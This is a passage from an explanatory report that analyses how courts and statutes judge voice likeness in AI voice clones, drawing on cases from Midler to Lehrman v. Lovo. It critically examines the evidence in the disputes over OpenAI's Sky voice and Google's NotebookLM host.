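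The trial judge had told the jury that people familiar with Waits's voice must have believed that he was performing. It wasn't enough that the singer reminded them of Waits or sounded like him. A listener study for this test would need to ask people who know the voice whether they believe they are hearing the real person. This strict standard may not bind later courts. In a footnote, Judge Boochever noted that the instruction had effectively added a requirement of actual confusion to Midler's test, and he declined to say whether that requirement was valid.

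The other parts of the test are looser than their scientific counterparts. The defendants' experts testified that a distinctive voice is not the same as a recognizable one, because recognition also depends on style and on whom listeners expect to hear. Listener research partly supports the point about expectations, but Judge Boochever found no legal basis for the distinction. Nobody had to measure how common such a voice was in a relevant population. The jury could rely on common sense, the recordings, and testimony from experts and other witnesses. To be "widely known", a voice had to be familiar to many people over a fairly large area. The court refused the defendants' request to exclude singers recognized only by their own fans.

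The defendants admitted copying Waits's style, which both sides agreed the law didn't protect. Their proposed definition of style, which the trial judge did not give to the jury, included phrasing and timing. Someone whose likeness lies mainly in rhythm could therefore have a weak claim under this test, even with a very close match on U3D, the measure of sound durations.

Waits also won a claim for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. The jury had to decide whether ordinary consumers would be confused about whether Waits sang in the commercial and endorsed the product. It could consider his style as well as his voice. Numerous witnesses testified that they had believed Waits was the singer, and the commercial was aimed at men aged 18 to 35, who were also part of his audience. His other claim depended on the beliefs of people who knew his voice, so an examiner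 who prepares evidence for both claims needs a separate panel for each.

### A narrow statute and a broad right

California's Civil Code section 3344 makes it unlawful to knowingly use another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The injured person can recover the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus the profits from the use. Uses in news, sports broadcasts and political campaigns don't require consent.

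For photographs, the statute explicitly requires that the person be "readily identifiable", which means that someone who views the photograph with the naked eye can reasonably determine that it shows the person complaining. A match that only face-recognition software can find would presumably fail this test, and a claim by someone who appears only as part of a crowd would also fail, because the person must be shown as an individual.

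The statute has no equivalent test for voices. Judge Noonan read "voice" to mean the person's actual voice, so the statute didn't help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. This reading is hard to apply to an AI clone, which is neither the person's own performance nor another singer's. California courts may have to deal with AI voices soon, since a judge there rejected Google's early attempt to end David Greene's lawsuit (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

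California's judge-made right of publicity, on which Midler and Waits relied, is broader than the statute and can apply even when nobody could mistake the output for the person. In a magazine advertisement for Samsung video recorders, a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry stood beside the game board from *Wheel of Fortune*, posed like the show's hostess, Vanna White. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, Judge Goodwin (1992) agreed that the robot was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, but held that the judge-made right protects a person's identity however an advertiser evokes it. Many women have blond hair and wear long gowns, but only White turned letters on that set, and the defendants themselves had called the advertisement the "Vanna White" ad.

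White's claim of false endorsement could also go to a jury. Judge Goodwin weighed eight factors courts use to judge the likelihood of confusion, including White's fame, the figure's similarity to her, the advertiser's intent and how carefully people choose the product. Similarity counted both for and against her, since everything about the figure suggested White but it was plainly a robot. She had no evidence of actual confusion, but the other factors were enough to get her to trial. She won $403,000 in 1994, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law.

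Judge Alarcon dissented, saying he could find no California ruling that allowed such a claim without the use of a name or likeness. Critics also objected that the decision gave famous people control over anything that reminds the public of them, at the expense of everyone who builds on popular culture. The decision is hard to reconcile with the jury instruction in Waits's case, under which reminding listeners of the singer was not enough. However, the two rulings decided different questions, since the Waits ruling upheld a verdict that a jury had reached under that strict instruction, while the White ruling only allowed her claims to go to a jury.

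Under the White ruling, a low similarity score would do little to protect the comedy app that badly imitates a politician, because everyone still recognizes the politician. The app's purpose would matter more. Judge Goodwin distinguished advertisements from noncommercial parody, and Judge Noonan treated informative and cultural uses of someone's identity as protected speech.

### Cloned voice actors in New York

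Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who sold recordings through Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. Lehrman received $1,200 from a customer who promised to use his recordings only for research. Sage received $400 for what the customer called test scripts for radio ads. In 2023 they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. The voice was "Kyle Snow", a stock voice from the text-to-speech company Lovo. Lovo also offered a voice called "Sally Coleman" that sounded like Sage. The company confirmed that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, but said it had permission.

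Lovo's letter made a memorization test unnecessary, and the dispute was about which laws protect a voice. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Judge Oetken (2025) assumed that the actors' allegations were true and decided which claims could go ahead. The most important surviving claim was under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that these sections don't cover digital replicas of living people, since New York had added a separate section for replicas of the dead. The judge disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait, and he saw no reason to treat voices more narrowly.

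The actors had to allege that people could recognize them in the clones. They submitted declarations from people in their industry and pointed to Lovo's claim that its voices were "practically indistinguishable" from real ones. Judge Oetken found this easily sufficient for an early stage of the case. Both are weak measurements because the colleagues presumably knew whose voice was in dispute, and a company advertising its clones has reason to exaggerate. But a developer that advertises how closely its clones resemble real voices will find it hard to deny the likeness later.

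Giving the clones invented names didn't help Lovo. The judge also distinguished copying a whole voice from borrowing a few of its features, such as tone or pitch. The New York claim doesn't require fame. The narrator from the invented cases would fail Midler's test because her voice isn't widely known, but she could sue in New York if people who know her voice recognize it in the product.

The actors' false-endorsement claim failed, although Waits had won under the same federal law. Trademark law protects signs that show buyers where a product comes from, and Judge Oetken concluded that the actors' voices were mainly the service they sold. He compared the voices to photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar. Ruth was recognizable, but the photographs were the calendar's content and didn't indicate who had made it.

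He was also concerned about coincidental resemblance. The Lanham Act doesn't require intent, so a rule that let Lehrman sue Lovo for using a similar voice might also let him sue a new actor whose natural voice happens to sound like his. The film star who objects to a hired actor's natural voice faces the same difficulty. Under Midler's test she would have to show deliberate imitation, and a casting call for someone who sounds like her would be better evidence of that than any similarity score.

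### Why copyright doesn't settle it

Copyright law has its own test of likeness, called substantial similarity. The owner of a work must first show that the defendant copied it, and then that the result is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. American courts ask whether an average lay observer would recognize the alleged copy as taken from the original. This test compares works rather than people, so it is not a ready-made test for voice clones.

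Someone can own a recording, but not the voice in it. As Judge Noonan put it, "A voice is not copyrightable. The sounds are not 'fixed.'" American copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual sounds, so a new recording that imitates them doesn't infringe that copyright, however good the imitation.

The distinction resembles the one between sample memorization and identity memorization. A model that reproduces a training recording, words and all, may infringe copyright. A model that has learned only the voice may not, even if listeners can't tell it from the speaker. In Lehrman's case the three main copyright claims had different outcomes:

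| What Lovo allegedly did | Ruling on the copyright claim |
|---|---|
| Played part of Sage's actual recording in presentations and online videos | Could go ahead |
| Sold new speech in the cloned voices | Dismissed, because imitating a voice doesn't copy a recording |
| Trained its model on the actors' recordings | Dismissed because the complaint didn't explain what training involves, but the actors could try again |

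Judge Oetken left open whether training on the recordings would be fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. If training is not fair use, a developer could infringe copyright during training even if the finished product does not sound like any specific person.

The speaker often doesn't own the copyright. A voice actor's clients usually own the recordings they pay for, and Young & Rubicam had licensed the song that Hedwig sang. A developer can therefore have permission to use every recording and still face a claim from the speaker.

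### When the data matters, not the sound

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) regulates how companies collect and keep biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, regardless of how the AI output sounds. Texas has a similar law. Meta paid that state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under it, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026).

That complaint is one of several lawsuits that audiobook narrators, podcasters and journalists brought in Illinois in May 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that the defendants include Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The suit against Google alleges that the company extracted voiceprints from thousands of hours of speech to build models for products such as Gemini Live and NotebookLM, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*.

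MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked the courts in late July to dismiss the cases. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it extracts voiceprints or that it produces a voice the public would recognize. Meta said that nothing supported the claim that it had used the plaintiffs' recordings. The plaintiffs concede that they don't know what the companies trained on. A membership test might help them, but existing tests have worked only on small, controlled training sets.

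The central question under BIPA may be whether the data could identify someone. In a separate Illinois case, Google (2026) argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it could. Meta raised a similar defense in California, where an Illinois woman had sued it under BIPA. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the judge refused to rule for Meta before trial because it was still in dispute whether the company had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. In *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg concludes that companies risk liability if their voice data could identify people, even if they never use it to identify anyone.

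Speaker-verification results are more relevant to this test than to any of the others. If a network can pick one person out of thousands from an embedding, it is difficult to argue that the embedding can't identify her. A developer that keeps a gallery of protected voices to avoid imitating people also stores data that can identify them, and it may need their consent to store it.

The established American tests compare as follows:

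| Test | Whose perception counts | How close the likeness must be | Intent or knowledge | Proof that courts have accepted or would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midler and Waits (imitated voices, California) | People who know the voice, under the instruction in Waits's case | They believe they hear the real singer | Deliberate imitation | Recordings, witnesses, experts, and evidence of how the defendants chose the singer |
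| White (identity, California) | People who see the advertisement | It evokes the person, even without a likeness | Not a separate element | The advertisement as a whole, and what its makers called it |
| Section 3344 (California) | For photographs, a viewer using the naked eye | For photographs, readily identifiable; for voices, the person's actual voice | Knowing use | The photograph or recording, and evidence of knowledge |
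| False endorsement (Lanham Act) | Ordinary consumers | Close enough, with other factors, to make confusion likely | Not required, but intent counts as evidence | Confused witnesses, surveys, overlapping audiences |
| Sections 50 and 51 (New York) | People who could recognize the person | Recognizable | Not among the elements | Early in a case, colleagues' declarations and the developer's marketing |
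| Copyright in a recording | An average lay observer | Substantial similarity, and the actual sounds copied | Not required | Evidence of copying and a comparison of the works |
| BIPA (Illinois) | Nobody's; the data must be able to identify the person | No likeness needed | Not required, but affects damages | How the company processes and stores voice data |

### Newer laws on replicas and deepfakes

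Legislators wrote several newer laws and bills with generated voices in mind. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, avoids the problem Midler had with California's statute by covering simulations of a person's voice as well as the actual voice. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual". The Act also applies to people who supply software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission.

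The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas. Its definition requires a replica to be both "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person. A California bill used nearly the same words, defining a digital replica as a highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". The bill amended the state's statute protecting people after their death, which, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, California revised in 2025 to deal with such replicas.

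Requiring both realism and identifiability excludes the crude imitation of the politician, which is identifiable but not realistic. This requirement does less to resolve the film star's case, because a synthetic voice made from a consenting actor's voice may be readily identifiable as the actor to his friends and as the star to everyone else. The definitions don't specify whose identification counts, so they leave open whether consent from one of the two is enough.

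The European Union's AI Act uses a different test, defining a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A voice can resemble a real person's without meeting this definition, for instance if it is obviously a machine speaking. The consequence is also milder, since the Act generally requires whoever uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, but doesn't require the person's consent.

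In 2025, Denmark's government proposed giving everyone, famous or not, a right against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. The proposal would add this right to the Danish copyright act as a separate protection for people, without treating a voice as a copyrighted work. It exempts parody and satire.

The Beijing Internet Court ruled on a cloned voice in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed recordings to a software company. The software company turned them into a text-to-speech voice, which Yin discovered in online videos. The court held that a person's rights cover an AI voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with that person from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. It also held that owning the copyright in the recordings did not entitle the media company to let others clone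 the voice. Yin received 250,000 yuan.

Yin's situation is close to the little-known narrator's, and the test the court used in Yin's case suits the narrator much better than the test in Midler's. Recognition within a professional field can be enough, so it might count if a panel of audiobook producers recognized the narrator, even if no one in a sample of the general public did.

None of these definitions prescribes a particular kind of proof, so the comparison comes down to the other three questions:

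| Law, bill or ruling | Whose perception counts | How close the likeness must be | Intent or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Not specified | Readily identifiable; a simulation counts | Knowing use, or knowledge that the person had not authorized it |
| NO FAKES Act (2025 version) | Not specified | Highly realistic and readily identifiable | Knowledge that the replica is unauthorized, or deliberate avoidance of that knowledge |
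| AI Act (European Union) | "A person" | Resembles someone who exists and falsely appears authentic | Not part of the definition |
| Danish proposal (2025) | Not specified | Realistic imitation | Depends on consent, not on intent to deceive |
| Beijing Internet Court (2024) | The public, or people in the relevant field | They can connect the voice with the person | Companies that were not at fault did not have to pay damages |

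### Measuring confusion with a survey

When a claim depends on what consumers believe, either side can commission a survey. These surveys differ from the listener studies described earlier because they cover more than resemblance. Someone who believes a company paid for permission to use a voice may be confused about endorsement, even if she knows a machine produced the speech.

In a common survey design, people who might buy or use the product hear the disputed voice as they would in ordinary life. The interviewer then asks open questions, such as who they think is speaking, whether anyone gave permission for the voice, and why they think so. Their reasons help separate recognition from guesswork. Another design presents the two products side by side or one after the other. This makes the resemblance easier to notice, so the design is most suitable when consumers would actually encounter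 both products.

As in an open-naming study, the result needs a baseline, so a control group hears the same words in a similar voice that nobody claims is a copy. Suppose 31% of the 200 people in the test group believe the film star provided or approved the voice, and 9% of the 200 people in the control group believe the same. The difference, called net confusion, is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points.

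The choice of control voice strongly affects the result. A control with a different accent from the star's inflates it, as it would in a listener study. A control almost as close to her voice as the disputed one shrinks net confusion toward zero, even if half of each group think they hear her. Each side benefits from a different control, so a court should hear the control as well as the disputed voice.

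American courts have not set a fixed percentage. In trademark cases, which mostly concern names and packaging, figures of 25% to 50% usually count as solid support for a finding of confusion, and lower figures have sometimes been enough. In *Exxon v. Texas Motor Exchange* (1980), the court treated it as evidence of confusion that about 15% of people connected the name "Texon" with Exxon. In *Mutual of Omaha v. Novak* (1987), a figure of about 10% supported an insurance company's claim against the seller of "Mutant of Omaha" T-shirts. In *Henri's Food Products v. Kraft* (1983), the court treated a figure of 7.6% as evidence against confusion.

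These percentages can't serve as thresholds for whether two voices sound like the same person, because VIPBench's listeners answered "same" for about a quarter of the pairs from two different speakers.

A survey isn't always necessary. Waits won with witnesses who had been fooled, and White's claim went to a jury without evidence that anyone had been. But Judge Oetken notes that a plaintiff who attacks an advertisement as misleading, but not literally false, needs evidence that it deceived or confused consumers. He also lists consumer studies among the ways to show that the public treats something as a brand. Lehrman and Sage had not shown that the public treats their voices this way.

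### Similarity scores in court

The laws described here don't specify a similarity score, and the judges in the Midler, Waits, White and Lehrman cases did not use one. A universal cutoff would be hard to write into law because scores from different networks aren't comparable. It would also give the wrong answer in some of these cases. White's robot would score below any reasonable cutoff for faces, and nobody may recognize a voice that scores high against an unknown speaker.

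A score can still help prove part of a case. If Lovo had denied using the Fiverr recordings, Lehrman and Sage could have offered a properly calibrated comparison as evidence that the clones came from their voices. The actors would still have needed listeners or witnesses to show that people recognized them.

A developer's scores may also become evidence of what it knew. The Doritos advertisers had to pay punitive damages partly because they knew the legal risk and broadcast Carter's imitation anyway. A developer that checks a new voice against a particular actress, gets a high score and releases the voice without investigating further could face a similar argument.

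## Two disputed voices: OpenAI's Sky and Google's NotebookLM host

The disputes over OpenAI's Sky and Google's NotebookLM host both began when people trying a new product thought they recognized someone from films or radio and asked whether the company had used that person's voice. OpenAI and Google both say they hired other actors. The evidence therefore has to distinguish a copied voice from a hired sound-alike, which neither a similarity score nor a listener's reaction does well.

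### Sky and the actress OpenAI hired

OpenAI released Sky in September 2023 as one of five voices for ChatGPT, then used it to demonstrate a new version in May 2024. Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an artificial companion in the 2013 film *Her*, called the voice "eerily similar" to her own. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* reports her account that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached her twice about licensing her voice, the second time two days before the demonstration. She declined. On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted the single word "her". OpenAI paused Sky soon after Johansson complained.

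OpenAI says it chose the five voices from over 400 submissions and hired the actress behind Sky months before Altman contacted Johansson. It has not named the actress, citing her privacy and safety. The Washington Post supported this account after examining documents and recordings and speaking to casting directors and the actress's agent, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice*.

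### Where Johansson ranked among 600 actresses

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky's voice with Scarlett Johansson's. The researchers, led by the computer scientist Visar Berisha, used several AI models to compare Sky's audio from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. They found that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the others were, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even more similar.

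A ranking is more informative than a single score. Synthetic speech may score low against any human recording, but that would lower every actress's score, so it shouldn't change their order much. The ranking also shows roughly how unusual the resemblance is.

Two percent of 600 is 12, so about a dozen other actresses in the group could be at least as close to Sky as Johansson is. If the 98% figure is rounded, there could be 9 to 15. If OpenAI copied someone in this group, the source is certain to rank in the top 2%, and nothing else singles anyone out, then Johansson is one of about 13 candidates and has a roughly 8% chance of being the source. That is far more than 1 in 600, but the same calculation applies to every other actress near the top. The analysis would often have supported a complaint from Hathaway more strongly than one from Johansson.

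The actress OpenAI hired may not be in the group. If 2% of professional actresses sound this much like Sky, a pool of 5,000 would contain about 100 of them. Johansson was also not a random choice, because listeners had already noticed the resemblance. Her high rank confirms they heard a real similarity, but she would probably have ranked high whether or not OpenAI copied her.

The laboratory also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's and that Johansson's voice was slightly breathier. Sky was more expressive than Johansson was in *Her*, and far more expressive than her ordinary speech. These differences don't rule out copying, since expressiveness depends on the script and a developer can change a voice's pitch. The researchers also estimated the length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) and got the same result for both voices. NPR doesn't report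 how many of the other actresses had the same estimated length, so it is hard to know how much this match adds to the evidence.

Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". A hired actress who sounds like Johansson would produce exactly this result.

### The analysis that found no match

Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, gave IT Brew a separate analysis that found no evidence of a match, and he considered it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice. DeepMedia had trained its software on both genuine and synthetic speech, which is an advantage here because networks calibrated on human speech can miss clones.

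The article gives no score, threshold or error rate, so the strength of this evidence is unknown. If the software misses 5% of clones and correctly rejects nearly all strangers, a "no match" result is about 20 times more probable without cloning than with it. If the software misses half of all clones, that result is only about twice as probable without cloning. Gupta said that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows whether it used her voice.

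Berisha's team measured how similar the voices were, while DeepMedia tested whether they belonged to the same person, so the two analyses are compatible.

The software engineer Peter Marreck made another comparison, between Sky and a clone of Johansson's voice that he created with ElevenLabs. Comparing two synthetic voices avoids some of the problems of comparing a synthetic voice with a human one. But a single clone from a different company's system can't show how an OpenAI clone of her voice would have sounded.

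### What remains open about Sky

Closeness to the recordings is the best supported of the four claims. Many people said they heard Johansson, but none of these analyses included a controlled listener study. Altman's post and the film had given listeners her name, and a warm female voice from a computer may remind people of *Her* no matter who is speaking. Sky had been available for eight months before the demonstrations, so comments from that period would be better evidence of spontaneous recognition.

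The evidence about training favours OpenAI. Records that the Washington Post examined point to another actress as the source of the voice, and DeepMedia's result is consistent with that. Hiring an actress for Sky makes it much less likely that the voice came from Johansson. It doesn't prove that the model never processed Johansson's speech, because developers may train a speech model on many people before teaching it a particular actor's voice.

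The legal claim depends mainly on intent. Under the California rule from Bette Midler's case, Johansson would have to show that OpenAI deliberately imitated her, which it could have done by hiring an actress who sounded like her. Altman's offers and his post suggest that he associated the product with her. But OpenAI says it hired the actress before Altman's first offer to Johansson, so the actress can't have been a replacement found after Johansson refused. The company also says Altman did not follow the casting closely and left it to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati told NPR that she didn't know what Johansson sounded like until people compared her with Sky. It is still unknown whether Altman ever told the casting team to use Johansson as an inspiration.

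### Tests that would settle the Sky dispute

OpenAI could give an independent examiner the hired actress's recordings without making her name public. The examiner would measure how closely Sky matches the hired actress and Johansson, using clones of other actresses made with OpenAI's system as controls. If Sky matched the hired actress as closely as those clones matched their sources, and matched Johansson only as closely as a sound-alike would, Sky would probably not be a clone of Johansson.

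This test wouldn't show whether OpenAI chose the actress because she sounded like Johansson. An examiner would need the casting call, the messages between the people who chose her, and the instructions she received in the studio. It could also help to rank the 400 or so auditions by similarity to Johansson. If OpenAI's choice of five voices was unrelated to that similarity, the chance that they would include the closest audition is 5 in 400, or about 1%. But a preference for warm, low female voices could raise that chance even if nobody had thought of Johansson, so the casting records would matter more than the ranking.

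A listener study should begin by asking people who haven't heard of the dispute whom the voice sounds like, without suggesting any names. Hathaway, Russell and other actresses who ranked near the top would be good controls.

### The people who recognized David Greene

David Greene hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade and now hosts the political podcast *Left, Right & Center*. In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM that turns a user's documents into a conversation between two AI hosts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a former colleague emailed Greene that fall to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Friends asked the same question, and Greene told the Washington Post that the male host even had his verbal tics, according to TheWrap.

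Greene sued Google in California in January 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) quotes an October 2024 review from the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, whose writer thought one voice "sounded eerily like" him. These reactions are better evidence than most comments on Sky because they came long before the lawsuit, from people who probably knew his voice well, and because they resemble answers to an open-naming test.

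They lack a baseline, though, because the complaint doesn't show how many of the millions of people who have used NotebookLM thought of another presenter or of nobody. The complaint also cites a review from the travel-technology site Web in Travel as a comparison with Greene, but the quoted passage never mentions him. It compares the hosts to "your typical NPR explainer", complete with "uhms" and "aahs", which suggests that listeners may be responding to a style of broadcasting rather than to Greene in particular. In that case, other public-radio presenters could have much the same complaint.

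Verbal tics are also ambiguous evidence because NotebookLM writes the script as well as speaking it. A filler word or habitual phrase can come from the language model, in which case it would still be there if Google replaced the voice.

For the audio filed with the complaint, Greene's side uploaded two excerpts from *Left, Right & Center* to NotebookLM, had the AI hosts discuss them, and offered the results for comparison with the originals. Each pair therefore covers the same subject and may share some wording, which can make the speakers seem more alike. A fairer comparison would use documents unrelated to Greene.

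### What a score of 53–60% means

Greene also hired a company that searches the internet for deepfakes. According to the complaint, the company's tests gave "a confidence rating of 53-60%", on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google used his voice to train the software. The company calls any score above 50% "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

Greene's score is almost certainly a cosine similarity written as a percentage, not a probability slightly above 50%. The scale has the range of a cosine similarity, including negative values, which a probability can't have. The body of the complaint doesn't call his score a cosine, but an attached email from the company gives the results as decimals and describes other presenters' scores as cosine similarities.

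| Voices compared | Score |
|---|---|
| AI host and Greene, WeSpeaker ResNet-34 | 0.61 |
| AI host and Greene, TitaNet-Large | 0.60 |
| AI host and Greene, a third network | 0.56 |
| AI host and Greene, SpeechBrain | 0.53 |
| AI host and the NPR presenter A. Martinez, two recordings | 0.35 and 0.28 |
| Greene and Martinez, the same two recordings | 0.34 and 0.24 |

Rescaling the cosines to run from 0% to 100% would turn 0.53 into 76.5% and 0.60 into 80%, but these percentages would not be probabilities. The complaint gives no likelihood ratio or prior odds from which to calculate a probability.

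The 50% cutoff is also doubtful, because the company applied it to four networks whose scores may not be comparable. On the network in the S2SCORE evaluation, for instance, pairs of strangers scored above 0.5 on average. The networks may also share weaknesses, so four similar results are not four independent pieces of evidence.

In the listener study by Barrington and colleagues, the closest-matched strangers averaged 0.6 on TitaNet, the same score that Greene and the AI host received on TitaNet-Large. Two different people can therefore score 0.60 on this family of networks.

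The two figures still can't be compared directly. Barrington and colleagues compared pairs of human voices recorded through the same web application, which tends to raise scores. Greene's test compared a synthetic voice with broadcasts, which may lower them, so his 0.60 could be more unusual than their figure. The versions of TitaNet may also differ. On the other hand, Barrington and colleagues searched for the closest person among 220, while the public had in effect searched a much larger group before anyone tested Greene.

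The email also lacks two obvious baselines: how Greene's recordings from different programmes score when compared with each other, and how known clones of him and of similar presenters score.

### The comparison with other NPR hosts

The company sensibly compared the AI voice with other presenters to check that it was not simply tuned to sound like NPR, and their scores were clearly lower than Greene's. But it compared the male voice with only four men, and the closest, Martinez, scored 0.35. The email doesn't identify the network that produced these scores.

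Four men can't show how rare Greene's score is. Even if one male presenter in ten scored as high as he did, the chance that four randomly chosen presenters would include none of them is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The highest share *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05

which gives a *p* of about 53%. The comparison therefore rules out little more than the possibility that most male presenters would score as high as Greene. The Arizona State comparison, with about 600 actresses, could detect much rarer resemblances.

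The choice of controls also matters, because two men who work for NPR can differ in accent, age and pitch. If Google hired an actor to sound like a friendly American podcaster, the controls should be men who could have got that job. Comparing the host's voice with several hundred of theirs would show whether Greene's is the closest match by a wide margin or one of dozens that are similarly close.

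Martinez's recordings are scored as about equally similar to Greene's voice and the AI host's, which one would expect if those two voices are close together in the embedding space. They could be close whether the host is a clone of Greene or a coincidental sound-alike.

### From resemblance to training

The company's chief executive went further and gave the "confident opinion" that Google's model "was trained on DAVID GREENE's voice". But a hired actor who sounds like Greene could produce the same scores, and the controls did nothing to rule that out.

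Greene argues that his voice and mannerisms could not appear in the output unless they had been in the training data. He also points to his fame and to Google's ability to collect radio programmes and podcasts. Access to recordings makes it plausible that Google trained on them, but it doesn't show that they shaped the NotebookLM host's voice. Greene also contends in his complaint that such models don't create anything new, but some speech models can create new voices.

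Even finding Greene's programmes in Google's training data wouldn't settle whether the male host's voice was based on his. Google could have trained on thousands of speakers, including Greene, and then built the host's voice entirely from an actor's recordings.

Google calls Greene's allegations "baseless", according to Newser's *Radio Host Alleges Google's AI Podcast Voice Mimics Him*. It says it based the voice on a professional actor it hired, according to the summary in Vondran (2026), *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*. OpenAI offered the same defence, and Google's version has the same limitation. Hiring an actor would explain where the voice came from, but not why Google chose that actor or what it asked him to do.

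### What the courts have and haven't decided

Greene makes four claims under California law: violation of the publicity statute (section 3344), violation of the judge-made right of publicity, unfair competition, and unjust enrichment. In March 2026 Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that all four claims were really about copying his recordings and so fell under federal copyright law (Google, 2026). Google was describing Greene's allegations and expressly admitted nothing, so its argument is not evidence that it used the recordings.

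Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court on July 23. He found in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the claims concern the use of Greene's voice and identity in the product's output, and that copying was at most a means to that end. A voice can't be copyrighted, so Google had failed the first part of the test for moving the case to federal court. The judge called the claims "just like those in *Midler*, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

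The order decided only which court should hear the case, not whether the host sounds like Greene, whether Google trained on his recordings or whether Google broke the law. The judge did not rule on Google's motion to dismiss or on the second part of the copyright test, which is whether the rights Greene asserts are equivalent to a copyright owner's. He noted that copyright law would block any part of the unfair-competition claim that rested on the act of copying.

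In October 2026 Coats reported that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. The case can continue, and Google can still dispute every fact. The judge didn't weigh the evidence at this stage, so the ruling is not a finding on the 53–60% score or the company's conclusion about training.

After the July order, the training question matters less than the complaint suggests. Under the judge-made right, Greene could win by proving that Google deliberately used a hired actor to imitate him. Training could matter more under section 3344, because the court in Midler's case read "voice" in that statute as the person's actual voice. That reading would favour Google if it built the host from another man's recordings. If it used Greene's, the state court would have to decide whether a synthetic copy counts as his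 actual voice.

### Tests that would settle the NotebookLM dispute

The best starting point is the material Google used to create the male host. If Google hands over the actor's recordings, an examiner can score how closely the host matches the actor and Greene, with clones from Google's own system as controls. Greene's lawyers may also be able to find out what instructions the actor received. Vondran suggests asking whether the developers mentioned Greene or NPR-style broadcasting, and whether anyone asked test listeners whom the voice resembled. An instruction to sound like Greene would be strong evidence of deliberate imitation whatever the scores, and much stronger than an instruction to sound like public radio.

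Searching Google's data for Greene's name and voice could establish whether the company trained on his recordings. Rebuilding the host with and without those recordings would show whether they affected its voice. If rebuilding were too expensive, the remaining option would be a membership test, which is unproven on models of this scale.

The listener study's panel should include regular public-radio listeners who haven't heard of the lawsuit, as well as people who don't know Greene's voice. They should hear the host discuss neutral subjects, mixed with other AI hosts and with human presenters with a similar delivery. To separate the voice from the script, the examiner can have a clearly different voice read the host's words with the same timing, then have the host's voice read plain text without filler words. People who name Greene only in the first test are recognizing a style that others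 may share, while those who name him in the second are reminded of him by the voice itself.

All these tests should use saved audio from the period in dispute, because Google has updated NotebookLM several times since 2024 and the current host may not sound exactly like the one Greene's colleague heard.

| Evidence | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sky: ranking among about 600 actresses | Johansson is unusually close to Sky, but others are often closer | The hired actress's score, and known clones for comparison |
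| Sky: DeepMedia's "no match" | Some evidence against a clone of Johansson | The score and the share of clones the software misses |
| Sky: public reactions | The voice reminded many people of Johansson | Open naming by people who hadn't heard her name in connection with it |
| Sky: casting records seen by the Washington Post | OpenAI hired another actress for the voice | Proof of why OpenAI chose her, and the model's full training data |
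| Sky: Altman's offers and post | Altman associated the product with Johansson | A link between Altman's interest and the casting |
| NotebookLM: scores of 0.53 to 0.61 | The host is closer to Greene than to four other NPR presenters | Greene's score against himself, known clones, and hundreds of similar men |
| NotebookLM: colleagues, friends and reviewers | Some people thought of Greene without prompting | How many did, and how often they name him for similar voices |
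| NotebookLM: the company's opinion on training | Nothing beyond the similarity scores | Training records, or a test that can tell training from a sound-alike |
| NotebookLM: Google's statement about an actor | A possible source other than Greene | The actor's recordings and instructions |
| NotebookLM: the July and October rulings | Greene can pursue his claims in state court | Any finding on likeness, training or intent |

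## Setting thresholds for safety evaluations and usage policies

A company that wants to avoid a dispute like those over Sky and the NotebookLM host has to decide in advance how close a generated voice or face may come to a real person's. The companies discussed here publish rules about consent, or error rates for related problems such as sexual images, but they don't publish a numerical limit on resemblance.

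### What companies check and what they publish

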